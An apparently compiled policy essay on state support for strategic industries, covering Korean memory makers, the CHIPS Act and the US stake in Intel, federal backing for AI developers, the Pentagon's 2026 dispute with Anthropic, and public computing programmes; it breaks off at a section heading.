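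By early 2025, SK Hynix had about 36 percent of DRAM sales, Samsung 34 percent and Micron 25 percent. With Korea at 70 percent and America at 25 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration by country was about 5,500, compared with about 6,000 when Japan had 75 percent and America 20 percent. So the rise of the Korean firms mostly moved the dominant position from Japan to Korea.

DRAM production became concentrated in fewer firms. Around 1990 some twenty companies made DRAM and the leader had less than a fifth of the market. By 2025, market shares gave a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,100. Rising factory costs and repeated price crashes would probably have driven out many producers anyway, and it is hard to know how much Korean state support contributed. The three largest DRAM makers now also supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need.

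SK Hynix came out of a merger that the government wanted. After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, officials pressed LG to hand over its chip business to Hyundai. The combined company nearly collapsed in 2001, and creditor banks, some of them state-controlled, kept it alive. The United States treated the rescue as a subsidy and imposed a duty of about 44 percent on the company's memory chips. SK, another chaebol, took control in 2012, and the company later became the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

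Inside Korea, the chaebol also became harder for the state to discipline. In 1985 the government broke up Kukje, one of the largest chaebol, after banks under its influence cut off the group's credit. In 2017 a court convicted Samsung's leader, Lee Jae-yong, of bribery in a scandal that also brought down the country's president. A new president pardoned him in 2022, and the government said this was needed to help overcome an economic crisis. By 2024 chips made up about a fifth of Korean exports. The state had helped build companies that gave the world another source of memory chips, but it then had a strong economic reason to treat their leaders leniently.

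### What separated the successes from the failures

| | Sales abroad | Rivals at home | Ease of switching to the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | About half | None of similar size | Low |
| CII and Bull | Smaller role; relied on French public buyers | Often absorbed by the champion | Low |
| Airbus | Most | None of similar size | Moderate |
| Korean memory makers | Most | Each other | High |

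Export discipline means that a supported firm has to win foreign customers who have no obligation to buy from it. Korean chip makers had this discipline because their home market was small, and Airbus had it because a few European airlines could not support an aircraft programme. Export discipline seems to have been necessary, but it was not enough, since Britain's ICL also exported heavily.

Competition at home was useful but not essential. Korea had several chip makers, and when one nearly failed the country still had Samsung. Airbus had no European rival of its size, but it had to compete with Boeing for every large order. Access to foreign technology does not distinguish the successes from the failures well either. The Korean firms needed it, but Bull also got technology from Honeywell, and ICL came to depend on Fujitsu's.

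Scale mattered mainly relative to the market leader. ICL was the largest specialist computer company outside the United States but was still a fraction of IBM's size. Airbus reached a competitive scale because governments paid for whole aircraft programmes, and the chaebol could cover early losses on memory chips with money from their other businesses.

Switching costs may best explain why the three industries had different results. A computer maker can replace one company's standard memory chip with another's fairly easily. An airline that switches manufacturers has to retrain pilots and mechanics, but it can compare aircraft by range, capacity and fuel use. A company that moved from IBM to CII had to replace or rewrite its software, so a better or cheaper computer won fewer customers than a better or cheaper aircraft or memory chip did. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation,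 but it fits Seabright's view that aircraft suit public support partly because they differ less from one another than many other high-technology products do.

### Capture, soft budgets and weak entry

Seabright objects to champions mainly because they are hard to stop. Politicians tend to back large, visible projects and keep paying after they fail, which economists call a soft budget constraint. Established firms are also better placed than newcomers to secure government support. He cites a study of British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, which found that half the growth in labour productivity came from better plants replacing worse ones. A champion that is too prestigious to close prevents this replacement. It can also block new firms from entering, as Bull's absorption of smaller French companies shows.

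Private investors also make bad choices, and Seabright knows of no rigorous evidence that politicians choose worse. Persistence can be an advantage. It made Airbus a credible competitor, and a stricter lender might have closed the company that became SK Hynix. Persistence seems to work best when the goal stays the same for decades, such as building a more efficient airliner. It worked badly in computers, where Bull kept building mainframes while customers moved to smaller machines.

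Frontier AI resembles both the aircraft and computer industries in some ways. Development costs are enormous, and many customers can switch models fairly easily, which helps a national champion as it helped Airbus. But an aircraft design can sell for decades, while a new AI model may lose its lead within months. A government would have to fund one generation after another, as Britain would have had to do to keep ICL level with IBM.

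A government could also come to depend on an AI champion, as Britain did on ICL. If tax offices, hospitals and the army all used one domestic developer's models, the government would find it hard to punish that developer or let it fail. Supporting two or more developers would make both easier, and South Korea's current AI contest at least begins with several. In a small country, though, each might be too small to compete abroad, which would leave the world no less dependent on the existing leaders.

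## The CHIPS Act and the US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, the only American company that makes the most advanced logic chips, which process data. It paid with money it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law meant to bring chip factories to the United States. The British government bought a similar stake, 10.5 percent, in ICL in 1968 to keep a domestic rival to IBM in business.

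### What the Act pays for

The US share of world chip-making capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, when American factories made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion to help companies build, expand or modernise factories, including up to $6 billion for loans and loan guarantees. It also created a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. Foreign companies can receive awards, but only for sites in the United States.

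The tax credit may well be worth more than the grants. If all the costs of a $20 billion factory qualified, the credit would come to $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. Companies do not have to compete for the credit, but they must start construction before December 31, 2026.

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) describes how the Department of Commerce chose 40 projects from 103 applications. Officials gave most weight to economic and national security, but also considered commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, training plans and wider benefits such as research spending. To judge a company's prospects, they looked at its market share, profits, existing customers and advance orders. It is sensible to check these before paying for a factory, but a newcomer has few of them.

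Companies spend their own money first, and Commerce reimburses them as they reach agreed milestones. Commerce can reclaim money from a company that breaks the terms. For 27 of the 40 projects, the company must share profits above a threshold, but Commerce set the thresholds so high that it does not generally expect payments. Some companies also promised the Defense Department priority access to critical technology. GAO describes no condition like the military's second-source rule of the 1960s, which required a supplier to teach a competitor to make its chip.

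### Who received the money

The table shows awards up to July 2025, in millions of dollars. Grants are what Commerce calls direct funding, and they include a small amount for training workers.

| Company | Projects | Grants | Loans | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | 7,865 | – | 25.4% |
| TSMC | 3 | 6,565 | 5,000 | 21.2% |
| Micron | 5 | 6,440 | – | 20.8% |
| Samsung | 4 | 4,745 | – | 15.3% |
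| Texas Instruments | 3 | 1,610 | – | 5.2% |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | 1,587 | – | 5.1% |
| SK Hynix | 1 | 458 | 500 | 1.5% |
| Twelve others | 15 | 1,668 | – | 5.4% |

The top four recipients received $25.6 billion of the $30.9 billion in grants, or 83 percent. The concentration index of the grants is about 1,830, roughly what it would be if five or six recipients had received equal shares. Commerce could not give any one project more than $3 billion, but this did little to spread the money because a company could win several awards.

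Most of this concentration reflects who was building. Commerce generally aimed to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital costs, and the median award covered 14.2 percent. Samsung's grant covered 12.8 percent of its planned investment. TSMC's covered about 10 percent of its original $65 billion plan, although TSMC also got a large loan. So the biggest recipients do not seem to have received a better rate than the others.

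Smaller awards have moved slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists 12 companies with preliminary agreements but no final award on public record as of June 2026. Their agreements total about $1.6 billion, a fifth of Intel's grant. Most of these companies make older or specialised chips, so funding them would not add a maker of AI processors.

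### New factories and existing suppliers

TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the only companies that make the most advanced logic chips in large numbers, all received CHIPS Act awards, and no new company has joined them. One could count Intel as a returning supplier, since its American factories were behind the leading edge in 2022 and it now makes chips of the newest generation. The grants probably played a limited part in that recovery. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion of its award before August 2025, though the prospect of more may have encouraged it to keep investing.

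The clearest change is where TSMC makes chips. TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for a factory in 2020, two years before the Act, and now plans to invest $265 billion there. Its first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and about the same share of them work as at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona factory in the second half of 2027, when it will have been selling 2-nanometre chips made in Taiwan for about a year. It broke ground on the fifth factory on December 4, 2026, less than four weeks before the tax credit's deadline.

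It is hard to say how much of this investment the Act caused. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC's chief executive cited demand from American customers.

The Commerce Department expects the US share of leading-edge logic production to rise from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. If Taiwan started with 92 percent and South Korea with 8 percent, and the American gain came entirely from Taiwan, the concentration index by country would fall from about 8,530 to 5,650. But the index by company would not change if TSMC owned all the new American factories.

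Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, could give customers more choice. Samsung plans to make 2-nanometre AI chips for Tesla there, but reports disagree about whether production has begun. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that it had. In November, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) put trial operations in December and mass production in 2027. The September report may refer to early test batches. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argues that Samsung's foundry business will recover only if the Taylor plant can produce enough working chips, and mentions Broadcom as a possible customer.

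Intel has mostly made chips for its own products. On November 18, 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production, but did not name the company. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which Intel has made only in small trial batches since June. The Japanese designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained why that deal did not count as the first. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also expanded an agreement to use Intel's packaging technology.

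Larger orders may depend on Intel's next process, 14A. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reports that all eight companies in its title are evaluating 14A. Intel has committed to volume production in 2028, but it was still losing money in July even though sales had risen 25 percent in a year (Shilov, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, 2026).

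The Act's subsidies for TSMC's Arizona factories may also have made it harder for Intel to win customers. An American chip designer worried about a war over Taiwan can now stay with TSMC by ordering from Phoenix. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company did not plan to "leave any food on the table for anybody else" (*TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand*, 2026). Subsidising both Intel and TSMC makes more sense as a way to increase American chip production than as a way to reduce dependence on TSMC.

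The new sites do change who could cut off supply. American buyers become less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan. They are not yet safe from one, because AI accelerators also need advanced packaging, and TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Buyers elsewhere become more dependent on the US government, which could already use export rules to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei and will have more direct legal power over factories on its own territory.

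### How grants became shares

Intel won its CHIPS Act award in November 2024. It was also due about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon programme for a protected supply of advanced chips. By August 2025 it was still waiting for $5.7 billion of the award and all of the Secure Enclave money. The government agreed to release this $8.9 billion in exchange for 433 million new shares, at about $20.50 each, and so became Intel's largest shareholder.

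Commerce also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award. The change matters most in Ohio, where Intel had delayed a new factory to 2030 and said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Intel was still building there in June 2026.

The shares give the government little formal power. According to 中财网's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the terms in Intel's filings, the government gets no board seat or extra information, and must vote with Intel's board in most cases. Some of the shares stay in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in the Pentagon programme. The voting rule mainly protects Intel's management. If every share is voted and the government votes its 9.9 percent with the board, opponents need 55.5 percent of the remaining votes to win.

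A separate option gives the government more influence over Intel's structure. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage Intel from selling that much of the business. The option has become a much stronger deterrent as Intel's share price has risen. In late October 2026 the government's existing stake was worth about $41 billion, or $95 a share. At that price, the government would gain roughly $16 billion by using the option, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

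### The federal portfolio

The Intel stake was the start of a much larger programme. By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's Lawfare article *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). They include producers of chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, and there are now also proposals for stakes in AI developers. 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion. Intel accounts for roughly 30 percent of that money.

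The totals vary because no agency publishes an official list, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). Some deals give the government warrants, or rights to buy shares later, which not everyone counts as stakes. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, had listed 39 deals by the end of July, 24 of them involving the Commerce Department. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the holdings appear in no budget document and have no watchdog. The 2008 bank rescues, by contrast, came with special congressional oversight and regular reports.

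Not every company with a CHIPS Act award has had to give up shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken any of its shares. The administration seems to decide case by case, which leaves companies uncertain about what they will have to offer in return for public money.

### Control, returns and a second source

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the government's growing involvement in private companies "state corporatism". *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack* (Lincicome, 2026) describes it as a threat to competition and innovation. Klaassen describes the stakes as "bids for control, without an exit strategy", unlike earlier bailouts, which were rescues. Supporters of the Intel deal see it as a fair return for taxpayers and a way to secure a second, American source of advanced chips.

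The government's behaviour gives some support to the charge of political control, though the voting terms do not. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) relays a report that Apple planned to use Intel after the White House pressed it to during talks on chip tariffs. Neither company has confirmed a deal. If the report is right, the government used its power over trade to find customers for a company it partly owns. That could help create a real alternative to TSMC, but it would also mean the government was influencing orders at both foundries.

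However, the government did not need shares to apply pressure. In 2025 the administration sought better terms from companies with CHIPS Act awards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that grants of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC's promise of another $100 billion that March had already lowered its grant's share of its planned investment from about 10 percent to just under 4 percent. Micron also raised its commitment and received an extra $275 million. Officials lose this leverage once a grant is fully paid, but a shareholder's influence has no end date, so the lack of an exit plan is a serious objection even with a passive stake.

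The returns so far support the case for the stake. The government received the shares for money it had already promised to give away, and by October 2026 they were worth more than four times that sum, down from a peak of $61 billion. The gain does not show that officials are good at picking companies, because chip makers were doing well everywhere. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier. The gain is also unrealized, and to collect it the government would have to sell its shares and give up the influence that some supporters value.

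The case for a second source is weaker. Fifteen months after the deal, Intel had announced a first 18A customer but had not shown that it could make a leading AI accelerator in volume for another company. It had been developing 18A for years before the government bought in, so even success would not clearly show that the stake had helped.

The option on Intel's foundry business may even make Intel a less attractive supplier. Like TSMC, an independent Intel foundry would have no chips of its own to favor over its customers' chips, but the option makes it very expensive for Intel's shareholders to spin off the foundry. The government may still be right to discourage a split, since the foundry depends on Intel's own products for most of its work and might not survive alone.

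## US government backing for AI developers

The companies that build frontier models have received no federal grant on the scale of the factory grant that led to the US government's stake in Intel. The government helps them mainly through tax relief, faster permits, contracts and export promotion, and some of this help goes first to the companies that own their data centres. The two large sums the White House has announced for Stargate and the Genesis Mission's consortium are private money.

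| Support | Main recipients | Sum | Who pays | Can a new developer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tax deductions | Profitable owners of equipment | No separate total for AI | Public | Yes, but it helps little before there are profits |
| Land, permits and power | Builders of large data centres | Mostly not cash | Public and electricity customers | Rarely, except as a tenant |
| Defence agreements | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Up to $200 million each | Public | Yes, after long vetting |
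| Genesis Mission | Research teams and their partners | $5 billion | Public | Yes, as a partner |
| Genesis consortium | The same research programme | $2.4 billion in tools and credits | 11 companies | Only as a donor |
| Export promotion | Groups selling complete AI systems | No fixed sum | Public | Yes, with partners |
| Stargate | OpenAI | Up to $500 billion | Private investors | No |

### Tax, land and power

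A July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment in the year they start using it. It treats research spending in the United States the same way. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of accelerators. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the deduction saves $2.1 billion in tax whether the company takes it at once or over the six tax years of the ordinary schedule. But at an interest rate of 8 percent, the slower saving is worth about $1.84 billion today. The faster deduction is worth about $260 million more, or 2.6 percent of the price.

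A start-up with no profits gets no immediate benefit from the deduction, because it has no tax to reduce. It must carry the loss forward to a year when it owes tax. If it rents its compute, the cloud company takes the deduction and may pass on some of the saving. Any company can use the deduction, but it helps companies such as Google and Microsoft most.

*AI First* (Yau, Haugen et al.), a report by two advocacy groups that oppose the data-centre boom, estimates that Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal tax in 2025. That figure seems to cover all of the companies' tax breaks, including ones unrelated to AI, and they will probably pay part of it later.

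Electricity is a tighter constraint than money for many data centres. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about what 80,000 homes use. It also called for loans, grants or tax incentives for such projects. The Energy Department offered four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to companies willing to build there. Officials have also pressed coal, oil and gas plants to stay open past their planned retirement. Yau and colleagues estimate that keeping every such plant open could cost electricity customers $3 billion a year.

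New developers seldom build anything that large, so they would normally benefit only as tenants. Federal help also does not extend to local politics. Local opposition helped block or delay 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Yau and colleagues.

### Contracts

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to civilian agencies for $1 for the first year, which brought them users but almost no income.

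Security vetting is the main obstacle for a newcomer. Anthropic needed 18 months to get the clearance that let it support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also needed separate certification for its cloud services. A start-up might go through several generations of models in that time. A newcomer can overcome this obstacle, though, since xAI was founded only in 2023 and the military now uses its models on classified work.

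### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme, led by the Energy Department, to speed up scientific research with AI. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported contributions from several agencies. Much of the money goes to scientists. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists nearly 300 projects, chosen from applications in all 50 states. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) adds twelve larger second-phase projects. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts these twelve awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

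Companies are nonetheless well placed in the programme. One call for proposals, worth $293 million, required every large team to have a private partner. More companies took part in the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A new developer could join a team as a private partner, and small teams did not need one.

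In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies would give the programme's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The companies are supporting public research, so these contributions are not a subsidy to them. But a credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and a start-up could hardly match such an offer. Scientists who build their work on one company's models may also keep using them when the credits run out.

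### Exports and Stargate

Another order of July 2025 required the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies propose packages, and those selected by the government can get help from its diplomats and export lenders. The programme has no fixed budget. A new developer can supply the model in a package, but it has to find partners for the rest, and foreign buyers will probably prefer a developer they already know. The government also uses export controls to decide which countries may receive the chips.

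Stargate is a privately funded plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. It looked like a government project because President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. The government contributed publicity and a promise to help with electricity, and the project can use the same tax rules as any other. Including the $500 billion in a total of public support would make that total many times too large.

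### Talks on public shares in AI developers

In June 2026 the White House began to discuss publicly whether Americans should own part of the leading AI developers. Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay a dividend to households. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April.

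In other recent deals, the government has given companies money in return for shares. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers on those terms. OpenAI would get no grant, so its motives are less clear. Altman's explanation is that Americans should share in AI's gains. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, said OpenAI might also want public goodwill, Trump's friendship or government contracts.

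Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism for the plan existed. Trump named Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as possible participants, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out. Trump was still exploring the idea in late June, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

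On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 percent each as well. At a valuation of $850 billion, OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a little over $300 for each American household.

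Senator Bernie Sanders had already asked for ten times as much, proposing in early June that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said his and Sanders's economic ideas were not "that far apart". Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue from the left that public shares could give citizens a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They fault Trump's existing deals for involving almost no public discussion. Yau and colleagues prefer other tools, including publicly owned computing, higher taxes and the break-up of the largest technology companies. Free-market critics object that all of this erodes the separation between business and the state.

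No agreement seems to have followed. In November Klaassen's Lawfare article on the federal portfolio still described stakes in AI developers as proposals.

### Votes, dividends and board seats

A 5 percent voting stake would let the government decide only close contests. If every share votes, the government's side would need about 47 percent of the remaining votes, instead of half. With a 50 percent stake, the government could block any ordinary resolution. Even that might matter less at OpenAI, because a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint the company's directors since 2025, whatever other shareholders want.

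Dividends give no control over a company, but they may change what the government wants from it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it. A safety rule that delays a profitable model would reduce the public fund's income. A 5 percent stake would add little to this conflict because the government already collects 21 percent of taxable profits. Receiving 5 percent of after-tax profits would raise that share by only about 4 percentage points, while a 50 percent stake would raise it by nearly 40.

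The sums per household would also be modest for a long time. If OpenAI, which still loses money, one day earned $50 billion a year and paid out half of it, a 5 percent stake would bring in $1.25 billion, or about $9 per household. Voters would be unlikely to oppose a safety rule to protect $9 a year, but they might oppose one to protect the roughly $90 from a 50 percent stake.

The larger problem with a stake in one developer is favouritism. Taxes give the government an interest in the profits of every AI company, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to want OpenAI to beat the others. If all the leading developers contributed stakes, as Altman suggests, the government would no longer have this reason to favour one of them over another. It would still have a reason to favour them over a later start-up, whose success would come partly at the expense of companies in which the public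 holds stakes.

A board seat gives the government one vote among perhaps ten, but also access to information about unreleased models, safety incidents and plans for new data centres. The government could use this information to regulate better, and also to act against a company it disliked. Directors normally have to act in the company's interest, so an official on the board would owe loyalty to both the company and the government. The government can get the strongest control with hardly any ownership. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let a president block the release of a model, or the sale of one to a foreign government, even if the government had invested no money.

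### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, owned no part of Anthropic when it tried to change the company's terms in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

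On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel Anthropic to comply. He was therefore threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

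After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on unrelated work. Government lawyers later said in court that the ban was narrower and that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

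The department argues that a military that builds operations around a model needs to know the model will work when ordered. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the justification, pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's safeguards and trained parameters. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic said reflected a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses.

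Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose human targets by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also said that it had no technical way to enforce its restrictions and could not see how the military used the model.

Two courts reached different results because the department had used two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled largely for Anthropic on the first law. It found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic kept back-door access to Claude after the military installed it, but by the time of the ruling it had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any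 other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The judge also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on the second law, a 2018 procurement security act. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that the act covers anyone who can alter a product so that it fails to perform, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no back door into Claude, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant the act to cover sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

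On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second label remains in effect for now.

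The department failed to direct Anthropic in the narrow sense that it did not get Claude on its own terms, but it got other models instead. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to rivals, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake and said the department now wanted several. With several suppliers, as with the second sources of the 1960s, one company's refusal could cause a delay but not much more.

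The purchases gave the department little leverage, since Anthropic was willing to lose an agreement worth at most $100 million a year. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat, and the California court found that the measures together threatened to cripple the company. The government's power to direct a developer therefore came mostly from law. Whichever company replaces Anthropic faces the same law, and Henderson warned that it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer that watched the dispute might well give way sooner.

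The government also finds it hard to shut out a developer with one of the best models completely for long. The California court noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, and the company became one of the Genesis consortium's donors two weeks after losing its appeal.

### The "Big AI State" thesis

Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, argues that the Trump administration is organising the AI market and that critics who accuse it of deregulation have misread it. The government reduces the risk of building data centres and power plants, opens foreign markets to American systems and takes shares in important suppliers. Chen thinks this could become a lasting industrial policy that props up technology, fossil fuel, property and investment companies at the expense of workers, communities and the environment.

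One objection is that private investors pay for most of the AI boom. Yau and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Chen's side of the argument, quote an estimate that the largest cloud companies spent more than $560 billion on AI in 2024 and 2025. The four defence agreements, at their ceilings, and the entire Genesis Mission total $5.8 billion, about 1 percent of that. Tax relief matters more, because the $50 billion in tax that three companies avoided in 2025 is nearly a fifth of the cloud companies' average yearly spending on AI. But profitable companies in other industries use many of the same tax rules. Most of the data centres would probably have gone ahead without special federal help.

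However, government spending understates the value of some of this support. If a data centre will earn $3 billion a year, connecting it to the grid a year sooner is worth up to $3 billion to its owner but may cost the government almost nothing. Chen's point about risk is therefore stronger than it appears from the budget figures. The point about ownership is weaker, at least for frontier models, because the government holds shares in chip makers and other suppliers but in none of the leading developers.

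A second reply is that several developers compete and the government has not chosen a champion among them. This is true, and it distinguishes the United States from Britain and France in the 1960s. Four developers got defence agreements of the same size, and the department has wanted more suppliers since its dispute with Anthropic. But competition among the current leaders is little evidence that others can join them. The tax rules favour companies with profits, the permits favour builders of very large data centres, and the contracts favour companies that can wait more than a year for clearance. These policies seem more likely to keep the present group of developers in place than to reduce it to one.

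Chen's thesis also leaves open whether the government or the companies have more power. Yau and colleagues describe a corporate takeover of the state, but the administration that promoted Stargate also tried to cut one of the largest developers off from every defence contractor. Officials have discretion over permits, export help and contracts, so a company that relies on this support has more to lose by refusing a government request.

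## Public computing in the United States, Britain and the European Union

US federal support for AI developers goes mainly to companies that already own data centres or hold defence contracts. Public compute is for those who have neither, usually university researchers and small firms, and the United States and Britain each have a programme to provide it. The EU has a network of public AI computers and plans seven much larger "gigafactories".

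### Who owns the machines

Renting 1,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each costs about $2.2 million a month, which few university groups can afford. If the state pays, researchers can train small models, study large ones and try ideas that no company would fund. Some of these researchers may later start companies that compete with the leading developers.

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It found that most public computing programmes mainly serve researchers, and warned that badly designed ones could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI, a risk that depends partly on who owns the machines.

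| Form | Owner | Who chooses the users | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machine | Government, university or national laboratory | A public body | Mostly to the maker of the computer and its chips |
| Voucher for commercial cloud | Cloud company | A public body, though users may choose the provider | To the cloud company |
| Part-public data centre | Usually a group of companies | A public body for the time it buys, the owners for the rest | To the owners |

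Owning a computer is usually cheaper for a government than renting one, provided the machine stays busy. If an accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the building, and $0.50 an hour to run, $30 million would provide about 21 million accelerator-hours over five years, compared with 10 million if the government rented at $3 an hour. But vouchers for rented computing can be used at once, while a new computer can take years to build and starts to age immediately. Davies and Vipra point out that vouchers, which India uses, may subsidise established cloud companies and do nothing to reduce dependence on foreign chips.

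### The American pilot

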